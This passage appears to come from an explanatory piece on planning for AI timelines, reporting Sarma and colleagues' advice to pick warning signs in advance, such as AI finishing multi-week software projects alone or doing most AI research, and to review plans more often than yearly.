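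A group that starts with A can also switch if the evidence changes. Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing in advance which signs to watch for, such as AI that completes several-week software projects on its own or AI that does more than half of all AI research. They think either sign should make planners reconsider any plan that depends on a long timeline, and they warn that a yearly review would be too slow to catch such a change.
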